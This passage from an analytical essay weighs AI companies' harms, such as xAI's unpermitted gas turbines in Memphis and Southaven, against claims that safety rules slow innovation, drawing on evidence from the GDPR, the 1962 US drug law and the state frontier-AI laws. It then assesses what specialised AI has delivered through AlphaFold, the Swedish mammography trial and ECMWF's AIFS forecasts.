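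The electricity grid could not keep up with xAI's demand. In January 2025 the head of the city's utility told the council that the amount of energy it could supply was "a physics problem, not a political problem". Power lines have limited capacity, and the utility has to study whether each large request would endanger other customers' service. Mathews (2025) reported in *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk’s lofty ‘Colossus’* that the utility was still having a substation built for xAI's first 150 megawatts and could not say when, or whether, it would supply the second 150.

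xAI filled the gap with gas turbines. It ran as many as 35 of them from about June 2024, without a permit or any controls on the pollution that causes smog, as E&E News' *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* reports. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) gives the dates on which the alternatives arrived, or were due to. xAI has since built a second and larger computer, Colossus 2, and powers it from Southaven, just over the state line in Mississippi, where a permanent gas plant is supposed to take over from the temporary turbines.

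| Source of power | Capacity | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary turbines, Memphis | up to 421 MW | from about June 2024 |
| First substation, Memphis | 150 MW | May 2025, about 11 months later |
| Batteries, Memphis (storage only) | 150 MW | May 2025 |
| Second substation, Memphis | 150 MW | due in autumn 2025, at least 15 months after the first turbines |
| Permanent gas plant, Southaven | about 1,200 MW | permit in March 2026, still under construction that July |

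Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* cites an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that an AI data centre can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. At that rate, waiting 11 months for the first 150 megawatts would have meant $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion in lost revenue, about 70 to 80 times the cost of the pay rise for 1,000 data workers.

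The sums in Southaven are larger. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI for allegedly installing at least 27 turbines there without permits. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) puts their capacity at 495 megawatts or more, which at Cleanview's rate is worth $5 billion to $6 billion a year. By July, state regulators had counted 69 turbines with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts.

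Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity at the two sites. xAI, now part of Musk's company SpaceX, told an appeals court in October 2026 that the Southaven facilities support Google's Gemini as well as Grok. It said that an order to shut off the turbines would make Grok "effectively cease to function" and cost billions of dollars, according to Bot Mutiny. xAI is fighting a lawsuit, so it has a strong incentive to describe the consequences as dire, but a data centre can't run without electricity.

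Suppose, for illustration, that a site provides 5 percent of the computing that AI research uses and has to wait 11 months for the grid. If overall progress slows in exact proportion, the field loses about 17 days. At the rate given earlier of 7,500 deaths per day of delay, that is about 125,000 deaths. If AI could prevent only 1 percent of all deaths instead of half, the figure is about 2,500.

The loss is probably smaller than either estimate. The last 5 percent of computing is likely to add less than the average 5 percent, and data centres use much of their computing to answer customers' questions. xAI could also have put some of its chips wherever there was spare power instead of leaving them idle, since it reportedly considered eight places before choosing Memphis. But using cleaner power would still have meant some loss in this case.

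It is less clear how much harm the turbines do. They emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs, worsen asthma and help to form smog. Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the Southaven plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, and that its original 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The turbines' actual emissions may be lower. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a more recent allegation of over 5,000 tons.

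xAI answers that the area officially meets federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles, and that monitoring and modelling show no violations. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), which also represents the NAACP, had said the year before that the Memphis area was not meeting the national standards for smog. One Southaven resident, Taylor Logsdon, set up her own air monitors. Over four months they showed fine particles above the federal daily standard about a third of the time, but they could not tell her how much came from the turbines. She has less doubt about the noise, which keeps her children awake.

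xAI's choice was never just between dirty turbines at once and clean power a year later. In July 2025 the county gave it a permit for 15 turbines in Memphis, on condition that it limited their emissions. xAI said that its equipment would make this the lowest-emitting installation of its kind in the country, according to Particle News. The technology was available, then, and the company had just raised $10 billion, as De Chant (2025) noted in *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center*. Ordering and fitting the equipment would have taken some time, but it need not have taken as long as a substation. At Cleanview's rate, running 495 megawatts for one extra month brings in between $410 million and $495 million. Even very expensive controls would be worth buying if they let a company open lawfully a month sooner.

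Mississippi's regulator says that all of xAI's existing turbines in Southaven have pollution controls. The NAACP says this is wrong and is asking the court to order the best controls available.

Other remedies would have needed no new technology. William Jerome, a Southaven alderman who thinks xAI has done nothing illegal, advises other towns to put data centres far from homes. In Memphis, xAI promised to build a water recycling plant, then stopped work partway through. A local water group says finishing it would cost $100 million, which is less than three days of Anthropic's payments.

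xAI can fairly say that it did what the state told it. In July 2025 Mississippi's regulator told the company that its turbines would need no permits, because each of them sat on a trailer and would stay for less than a year. A federal judge ruled in October 2026 that the plant is not a mobile source of pollution and let the lawsuit go ahead. The NAACP wants penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the original 27 turbines as a separate violation every day for a year, the total would be about $1.2 billion, no more than a quarter of what the electricity would earn at Cleanview's rate. The largest fine would therefore still leave a company with a strong reason not to wait.

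"Temporary" can also mean longer than a year. When the first turbines approached their limit in July 2026, the state let 13 of them run until the end of the year because the permanent plant was late. The newest may stay until July 2027. Such delays prolong the neighbours' exposure to pollution that defenders of speed describe as a necessary part of a short wait for something better.

### When small costs add up

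Defenders of the industry can reasonably reply that companies are asked for many remedies, not just one. A pay rise that costs 0.1 percent of the budget is trivial, but fifty such remedies cost 5 percent. For OpenAI, that would be $5.75 billion of the projected $115 billion, which could buy many chips. Delays can add up faster than expenses. Ten three-day reviews take a month if they happen one after another, and the same few senior engineers may have to answer questions in all of them. A company may also fear that if it alone adopts these remedies, less careful rivals will overtake it.

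But the total depends heavily on what goes into it. Ten reviews run side by side might take three days, if they don't all need the same people. The large costs also come from only a few measures. Going without 495 megawatts of power for a year would lose as much revenue as 250 to 300 of the $20 million pay rises would cost. Someone who fully accepted xAI's case for its turbines could still support better pay for data workers, safeguards for teenagers and a ban on AI images that undress strangers, at a small fraction of the cost of losing that power.

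Small harms add up in the same way, and the people who suffer them don't have a budget of billions to absorb them. A company worried about the length of the list could start with the measures that prevent the most harm per dollar or day, and stop when the next one would take more money or time than it is worth. Under that test, xAI would have blocked its feature from undressing real people before launching it, and left the argument about the substation until later.

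## Whether safety rules slow innovation

Politicians usually make the tradeoff claim about laws. In early 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told an international AI summit that the European Union was "late to the race" and blamed its digital regulations, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*. If he is right about rules in general, a remedy that looks cheap in a simple budget calculation could still slow research once it becomes law, by adding paperwork, legal uncertainty and fear of fines that the calculation leaves out. Economists have studied whether regulation slows innovation for more than fifty years, mostly in industries other than AI.

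### Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect across the EU in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and the largest fines are €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47 percent.

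The apps that disappeared had only about 3 percent of all users. The new apps that never appeared matter more, because developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so a rule that prevents half of all new apps will also prevent many successful ones. The number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent. Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, not counting any gain in privacy.

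Janßen and colleagues attribute a very large loss of apps to the GDPR, but the law may not have caused all of it. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had been purging outdated and low-quality apps at the time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from Google's store in a single day, weeks before the law took effect, and Apple's store saw no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues point out that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave as others, and that the departing apps had received fewer updates. But the Oxford researchers say the purge targeted both outdated apps and apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, so it would explain both patterns as well as the GDPR does.

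The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because it was just as steep on Apple's store, where Google's removal of apps can't explain it. But the end of a boom in apps could, and new apps had begun to decline on both stores before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues attribute that early decline to developers anticipating the law. They had no unaffected part of the world to compare with, since apps from Israel, India, Japan and three other countries outside the EU disappeared at about the same rate as European ones. Their survey of 650 German developers points to a smaller effect than the halving of new apps. One in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed, although the survey missed developers who had gone out of business.

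In *Innovation and the GDPR*, Martin and von Grafenstein (2026) reviewed the wider evidence. They had planned to call their paper "Much Ado about Little", but changed the last word to "quite a lot" after reading the studies. Despite serious doubts about the app study, they conclude that the GDPR significantly harms innovation in Europe. Most of the measured effects are small, but the number of venture capital deals fell by 22 to 25 percent relative to American trends, and young companies that relied on data suffered most.

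Whether innovation fell depends on how researchers measure it. German firms earned as much from new products as before, at least until 2020, but those products became less original. According to ZEW's *How Stricter Data Protection Regulations Impact Innovation in Firms*, the share of turnover from products new to the firm but not to the market rose by 0.9 percentage points in firms that felt hampered by the law. Martin and von Grafenstein report that sales of truly new products fell.

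Critics of the tradeoff claim should worry most about the evidence on medicine, because the claim's defenders promise cures. One Scandinavian group of medical researchers reported spending more time complying with the GDPR than doing research during a three-year project. *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* followed the world's largest spenders on research and found that drug and biotechnology companies had cut their research budgets by about 39 percent four years after the introduction of strict privacy laws. That cut is much larger than most of the effects in Martin and von Grafenstein's review. The data cover 2013 to 2023, so they include a pandemic that changed drug companies' budgets for other reasons, but even a cut a tenth as large would matter.

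Meanwhile, websites continued much of the online tracking that people had complained about. European visitors to European news sites received an average of about 87 third-party cookies just before the law took effect, 32 just after, and 58 later. On this evidence, Europe gave up some medical research for only a modest reduction in tracking.

Part of the problem was how officials and lawyers applied the law. Researchers at a German university hospital shared very little patient data. They blamed the German interpretation of the GDPR and said the Dutch and Austrian ones seemed more helpful. In Finland, the GDPR did not reduce medical registry research, but a later national law did. As a remedy, Martin would loosen the restrictions on using data, while von Grafenstein thinks the GDPR already allows most research and that uncertainty about the law is what hinders it.

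### New medicines after 1962

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) is the classic study of a safety rule that slowed innovation. It examined a 1962 US law, passed after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, that required companies to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug worked. They already had to show that it was safe. The study found a steep decline in new drugs after the change, from an average of 43 a year in the decade before it to 16 a year in the decade after, according to Econlib.

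The number of new drugs could have fallen after the 1962 law for other reasons, so Peltzman built a model that matched the market before 1962 and used it to estimate how many there would have been without the law. He estimated about 41 a year, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020). That is 25 a year more than the actual number, or 250 over a decade.

Some of those 250 would have been useless, and the law was meant to keep such drugs off the market. Peltzman therefore used experts' evaluations of the drugs to compare the value of the effective drugs that patients never got with the money they no longer wasted on ineffective ones. The loss was much greater than the savings, and he put the net damage at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on all drug purchases.

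The FDA and others replied that the industry had run out of easy discoveries. That may be part of the explanation, but a shortage of them should have affected every country, and the number of new drugs fell much more sharply in the United States than in the rest of the world. A better objection is that a model of the years before 1962 can't separate the effect of the new law from that of other changes at the time. Thalidomide, for example, may have made companies and doctors more cautious even without the law.

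*Peltzman Revisited* applies the same kind of analysis to more recent changes. The rapid approval of COVID vaccines in 2020 brought very large net benefits, as Peltzman might have predicted. The paper also finds that making it easier to sell generic drugs discouraged innovation, but consumers gained more from the extra competition than they lost. People can therefore be better off with somewhat less innovation, so showing that a rule reduces innovation is not enough to show that the rule is bad.

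Peltzman's study is probably the best historical evidence for the tradeoff claim. It concerns an unusually demanding kind of rule that bars a company from selling a product until a regulator agrees that it works. If governments required the same for every new AI model, they should expect some delay.

### Rules that encourage innovation

In 1991 the business professor Michael Porter argued that strict but well-designed environmental rules push companies to invent things they would otherwise have neglected, an idea economists now call the Porter hypothesis. In *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, Meyers and de Streel (2026) find reasonable support for the claim that such rules redirect innovation or prompt new kinds of it. They consider the stronger claim, that the rules make companies more productive overall, more controversial.

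*Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined 58 papers and found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation. The effect on profits is less clear. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) reviewed 103 publications and noted that researchers had reached little consensus on how often the resulting inventions offset the cost of complying with the rules.

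Even the encouraging result is limited, because environmental rules specifically reward green innovation. A carmaker that moves ten engineers from engines to exhaust filters will patent more filters and perhaps fewer engines. Similarly, a law against deepfakes would probably lead to better detection, but that wouldn't show whether medical AI had slowed down.

Meyers and de Streel recommend strict goals that leave companies free to choose how to meet them, provided that companies have a practical alternative to what they do now. A limit on a data centre's nitrogen oxide emissions would fit this advice better than a ban on gas turbines, because the operator could choose between better controls, batteries and power from the grid. Economists often favour taxes on pollution for the same reason, but the evidence is mixed. *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness* (Mansouri and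 Tounsi, 2026) found that environmental taxes increased research spending in developed economies but had little effect on it in developing ones. *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector* (Herzer, 2025) describes earlier studies in which direct rules were associated with more green patents, while taxes and similar measures were associated with no change or with fewer.

The law professor Anu Bradford makes the best-known version of this argument for technology. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she argues that American technology companies owe their lead to more basic features of the country's legal and technological system, which Europe has failed to reproduce. Europe's venture capital, for example, was weak long before the GDPR. If she is right, Vance can't infer from Europe's lag that its regulations caused it.

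But Bradford's argument doesn't rule out that regulations slowed innovation, even if other factors mattered more. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) goes further than the evidence when it extends her argument to AI and calls the sacrifice "largely illusory". It argues more convincingly that common rules can help new companies enter a market. In the 1990s, for instance, the EU made a single mobile phone standard compulsory, and Meyers and de Streel credit this with helping Nokia and Ericsson become world leaders. Common rules only help if companies can understand them, however, and about 80 percent of German companies still describe legal uncertainty as a key problem with the GDPR.

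### What the AI laws require

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, and the EU has a much broader law.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
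| New York RAISE Act | almost the same companies; academic research at universities is exempt | similar, but with 72 hours to report incidents | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | developers of the most advanced models | similar, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | providers of general-purpose models, and companies that sell or use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring | document models and respect copyright; test the most powerful models for serious risks; control risks in sensitive uses | in stages from 2025 |

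The Californian law, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places few demands on companies. They write their own safety frameworks and must follow them. They must also tell the state every few months about the catastrophic risks of models they use internally, but they don't need permission to release a model. They can include the report required for a new model in the document about its abilities and risks that most of them already publish. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that could have to pay it.

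A California Assembly analysis shows that legislators weakened an earlier draft to satisfy opponents, including by dropping independent audits and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Illinois has since enacted an audit requirement. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Skadden lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), describes the state laws as an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws substantially harmonised and says that together they amount to a national standard. The second description seems more accurate, because a company that meets the strictest version of each duty will largely satisfy all three states.

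The state laws also have little to do with most present harms. SB 53 mostly concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. Low pay for data workers, sexualised images, pollution from turbines and the suicide of one teenager all fall outside that definition. Even proof that SB 53 had delayed nothing would therefore not show how a law on chatbots for children might affect innovation. The EU AI Act is more relevant, since it covers uses of AI that can already lead to discrimination.

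### What compliance costs

Good estimates of what companies spend to comply with the three state laws are hard to find. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, looked at a different Californian rule, which requires companies to assess privacy risks. The official estimate was 120 hours of work in the first year. The chatbots Claude and Grok, asked to play compliance officers, estimated 400 to 580 hours. Those figures are only guesses, but the essay is right that official estimates of this kind are often unreliable.

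At the highest guess, 580 hours, a start-up with five employees would lose almost 6 percent of its roughly 10,000 working hours in a year, while a company with 1,000 employees would lose about 0.03 percent. This difference is the main reason data protection law hurts small companies most. It may also explain why *Regulation as opportunity* (Cao and Kretschmer, 2026) found the odd result that large American financial companies with more business in Europe saw bigger increases in revenue after the GDPR. The law may have forced them to put their data in order, and they had the hours to spare for it. Martin and von Grafenstein note that the sample had only 11 companies.

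A modest cost per company also becomes a large total when enough companies must comply. The AEI essay *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, as copied on the forum LessWrong, gives official first-year figures totaling about $3.4 billion for California's whole package of new privacy rules. But Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 applies to only about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. If each employed 50 people at $400,000 a year just to comply, it would spend $20 million a year, the same small sum as the pay rise for 1,000 data workers.

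SB 53 will probably have little effect on innovation, because very few companies have to comply, all of them are rich, and no regulator can hold up a release. The 1962 drug law did let a regulator hold up releases, and the GDPR covers many companies, including ones that aren't rich. The EU AI Act is more like the GDPR, because it applies to many smaller companies and leaves them to work out what broad principles mean in practice. Meyers and de Streel report frequent criticism that it creates disproportionate barriers for European AI companies. Their project had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, among others, but the concern is consistent with what happened under the GDPR.

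A rule that costs companies little can also be useless. Meyers and de Streel warn that weak regulation may burden companies without changing what they do. Much of SB 53 repeats what the leading developers had already promised, and its main practical contribution is that large developers can now be fined for breaking their own promises.

### Why the releases of 2026 prove little

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept releasing new frontier models rapidly throughout the year. This somewhat supports the case for regulation, because it rules out the idea that such a law would halt the industry.

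The pace of model releases can't rule out a small delay from a safety law. Suppose a company would have released a model every 60 days without the law, and one every 63 days with it. The company would release about 5.8 models a year instead of 6.1, and nobody outside the company would notice. Larger effects could also stay hidden, because companies were spending more on computing and using AI to do more of their own research. If those changes doubled the speed of progress and the law then cut it by 10 percent, progress would still be 1.8 times as fast as before.

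The effect of California's law can't be measured directly, because nobody can observe 2026 without it. Researchers sometimes compare affected companies with similar ones that a law doesn't touch, but the leading American developers all do business in California, and Chinese developers differ from them in too many other ways, including their access to chips. Too few companies are above the $500 million threshold to compare those just above it with those just below. Janßen and colleagues had the same difficulty with the GDPR, even though they had millions of apps to study.

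A law's effects on innovation may also take more than a year to appear. In 2019, a year after the GDPR took effect, 14 percent of German companies surveyed by the industry association Bitkom said that it had caused innovation projects to fail or kept them from starting. In every survey from 2020 to 2024, at least 56 percent said so. These are companies' own opinions of a law that many of them dislike, but the increase suggests a delay.

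The companies have better evidence than anyone else, because they know when each model was ready, when they released it and what they were waiting for in between. A developer that believes a safety law delayed it by three months could publish those dates.

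## What specialised AI has delivered

Better pay for data workers, safeguards for teenagers and safety laws would all leave the industry building general-purpose models. Hao would rather it built specialised systems, and AlphaFold is still her main example. At a conference at MIT in March 2026, she called it a "small, task-specific AI model tackling a well-scoped problem", according to MIT News' *What's the right path for AI?*. She said it brings enormous benefit but needs no fast supercomputers, because the model and its datasets are small. She has also said that it causes no mental health crises, content moderation harms or large environmental damage. DeepMind published a detailed account of how it built AlphaFold, so anyone can check most of these claims.

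### How AlphaFold works

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but the shape is much harder to find. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2026) estimate that finding one shape by experiment costs $100,000 or more and takes months to years. Experiments have revealed the shapes of fewer than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of millions of protein sequences in public databases.

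AlphaFold 2, the version that won the Nobel Prize, predicts the shape from the sequence. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe how it does this:

1. The system searches large databases for related sequences from other organisms. It lines them up in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain.
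2. The table holds clues about the shape. Suppose that positions 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein. A mutation at position 12 may spoil the fit unless position 80 changes as well, so over millions of years the two tend to change together. Positions that change together are therefore probably neighbours, even if they are far apart along the chain.
3. A neural network turns these clues into a second table, which describes how every pair of positions is related. The network has 48 blocks in a row, and each block uses both tables to improve the other. It also checks positions in threes, because a real shape has to obey geometry. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
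4. Another part of the network builds the shape. It starts with all the amino acids piled up at a single point, then moves and turns them all at once. At this stage it lets the chain break, which makes it easier to correct every part at the same time.
5. The system feeds the result back into the network and goes through the whole process again, for four passes in all.
6. It produces the position of every atom except the hydrogens, along with a score from 0 to 100 for how confident it is about each amino acid.

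AlphaFold is useful in large part because its confidence scores show biologists which parts of a prediction to distrust. Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between the scores and the true accuracy of predictions for 10,795 protein chains that the network had not trained on.

The network learned mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures that then covered about 100,000 different proteins. DeepMind also used a trained version of the network to predict the shapes of about 356,000 more, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these and the archive's structures.

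In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method's median error was 2.8 ångströms. On the contest's 100-point scale, the winning teams had rarely averaged more than 40 up to 2016. AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90, a score the judges had long treated as equal in accuracy to an experiment.

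DeepMind put 365,000 predicted protein structures in a free database in July 2021, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later it had released more than 200 million, one for nearly every known protein. By late 2025 it counted more than three million users.

### What it took to build

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. Each chip has two cores, so this took 64 chips. Their peak speed is about 1.23 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and 11 days is 950,400 seconds:

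64 × 1.23 × 10¹⁴ × 950,400 ≈ 7.5 × 10²¹ operations

The true figure is lower, because chips don't run at their peak speed for days on end. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how much computing AI models use, estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to need more than 10²⁶ operations, in February 2025. That is over 13,000 times the figure for one AlphaFold 2 run. DeepMind trained five final versions of AlphaFold 2, plus at least one earlier version to produce the extra training data, but six full runs would still use less than a two-thousandth of Grok-3's total. Both figures leave out failed experiments. Grok-3's scale is no longer unusual, since Epoch AI projected about 30 models above the same threshold by the start of 2027.

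If each chip and its share of the cooling drew one kilowatt, which is a generous estimate, six training runs would have used about 100 megawatt-hours of electricity. The first substation for xAI's Colossus can deliver that in about 40 minutes. Filling the database probably took more electricity than training. A medium-sized protein needs about a minute on one processor, so 200 million of them would need 3.3 million hours and, at one kilowatt per processor, about 3,300 megawatt-hours, which the substation can deliver in less than a day. Searching the sequence databases takes some further computing, but Hao is clearly right that AlphaFold has done no large environmental damage.

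She is right about the other two harms as well. AlphaFold outputs a list of atoms and their positions, so people do not confide in it. Its training data contain nothing violent or sexual, so no contractor in Kenya had to screen them for such material.

Her description of the datasets as small is only partly accurate. One of the databases that AlphaFold searches for related sequences covers 2.2 billion proteins, many of them from samples of soil and seawater. The archive of solved structures is small, but it was expensive to produce. At Hill and Stein's price of $100,000 each, 100,000 structures would have cost about $10 billion. AlphaFold was cheap to train because scientists had already spent nearly fifty years producing the data it needed. In a sense, these scientists were AlphaFold's data workers, and they got salaries and careers in return. A field without such an archive couldn't build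 a similar system for just the price of running 64 chips.

Some specialised models are large. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese model of proteins that works like a chatbot's language model, but on amino acids instead of words. Its developers trained it on 768 chips for more than five months in 2023. This took about 6 × 10²³ operations, at least 80 times as many as one training run of AlphaFold 2. According to Epoch AI, the largest models of this type use roughly ten times as much computing as the largest ones built for a narrower purpose, such as AlphaFold. xTrimoPGLM-100B still used less than a hundredth of the computing that Grok-3 did.

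### What biologists have gained

AlphaFold's accuracy is beyond serious doubt, but its value depends on how people use the structures it predicts. Hill and Stein studied its effect on research using about 570,000 proteins that experts had picked out as especially important. For the 8 percent that had an experimental structure before July 2021, AlphaFold's predictions added little new information. For the other 92 percent, the predictions were the first good structures available. If AlphaFold helped, research on the second group should have grown faster than research on the first.

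Andrea Pauli's laboratory had found a protein on zebrafish eggs that was essential for fertilisation, but didn't know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold supplied the structure of another protein, which nobody had connected with reproduction. This led the team to suspect that the second protein joins with two other sperm proteins to make recognition possible, and experiments supported the idea.

The 15 to 40 percent figure compares one group of proteins with another, so it doesn't measure how much more biologists learned in total. Some biologists may have moved from well-known proteins to neglected ones. AlphaFold also didn't replace the expensive experiments. Scientists still use them to solve structures at almost the same rate as before, often starting from AlphaFold's predictions.

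Hill and Stein found no such growth in early work on drugs. Most drugs work by sticking to a protein, so an early step in developing one is testing which molecules stick. In the three years after AlphaFold's release, researchers did not noticeably shift these tests towards the newly covered proteins. The data are noisy, and drug companies keep much of this work private. It is also early, since a new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to reach patients. Even saquinavir, an HIV drug that regulators hurried through during the AIDS epidemic, took six. But people who defend AI in general by saying that it is already curing diseases, and cite AlphaFold as proof, are claiming much more than the evidence supports. So far, Hao's "enormous benefit" has also gone much more to biologists than to patients.

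Part of the difficulty is that drug designers need to know more than one fixed shape for a protein. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the prediction of structures. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, he points to related problems that nobody has fully solved. Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes or how other molecules will bind to them. DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 does predict interactions with DNA and possible drugs, but Moult still considered these problems not fully solved in 2026, two years after its release. AlphaFold 2 is also much less accurate for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives, because step 2 depends on those relatives.

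Biologists have also taken up general-purpose models. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that 17 percent of biology preprints acknowledged using language models, almost as many as acknowledged specialised tools. Researchers may acknowledge a language model that only helped with their English, so these figures are weak evidence of which kind of AI produces more discoveries.

### Reading mammograms in Sweden

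The evidence for benefits to patients is stronger in breast screening, where researchers have tested a specialised system in a large randomised trial. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but the country has too few radiologists. The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to one in which AI shared the work.

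The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine. Its makers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 scans, according to The ASCO Post. Radiologists still read every scan, with one reading each scan that scored 1 to 9 and two reading each that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

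Earlier results had shown that the AI group's method found 29 percent more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading by 44 percent. It was harder to determine how many cancers the method missed. Researchers estimate this by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reported the final count.

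| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AusDoc's headline is too strong. The AI group had 12 percent fewer interval cancers, but a difference of 11 cases among more than 100,000 women could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The researchers had set out to show only that the rate with AI was not more than 20 percent worse. The data are compatible with anything from 35 percent better to 18 percent worse, so the method narrowly met that standard.

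The rise in the share of cancers caught is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.031), but its benefit to patients is harder to judge. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, but only 11 fewer turned up in the AI group over the following two years. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found until a later screening, and a few might never have caused trouble. Finding a cancer early often makes it easier to treat, but some women may have had treatment they didn't need. Measuring how many lives the method saves would require comparing deaths in a longer and probably much larger trial.

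The 44 percent saving in work is valuable even if the extra cancers detected turn out to matter little. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun using the method, which the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, says mostly requires adding software to systems that hospitals already have. The researchers checked whether the software did harm before most regions adopted it, whereas the plaintiffs suing OpenAI accuse the company of releasing products first and learning from what happens.

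### Forecasting the weather

In her talk at MIT, Hao also praised Climate Change AI, a project whose tools include forecasts of extreme weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, already uses AI to forecast the weather every day. In February 2025 it began running its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) alongside its older system, which calculates the weather from the laws of physics.

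Both systems start from the same estimate of the current atmosphere, which ECMWF produces by combining a recent short forecast with about 60 million observations from satellites, planes, ships and ground stations (ECMWF, 2025). AIFS then uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead. It feeds each prediction back in as the current state, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. AIFS learned how weather develops from records that go back to 1979, rather than being programmed with the physics.

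*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the model took about three days on part of a European supercomputer, and that a ten-day forecast now takes two and a half minutes on a single chip. ECMWF reports that AIFS uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast than the physics-based system and beats it by up to 20 percent on many measures, including the paths of tropical cyclones. In July 2025 ECMWF added a version that makes 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes (ECMWF, 2025). In May 2026 it launched a second generation that also predicts waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026).

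A version of AIFS from before the official launch sometimes predicted negative amounts of rain, and ECMWF had to correct another rainfall problem six months after the launch. AIFS also has a coarser grid, with points about 30 kilometres apart, compared with 9 for the physics-based system. Lang and Magnusson (2025) report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the physics-based system was still better at predicting wind speed near the ground. When Storm Hans dropped up to 446 millimetres of rain in a day on parts of the Alps in April 2025, both systems predicted too little, and AIFS was further off. AIFS was more accurate for a heatwave in France two weeks later.

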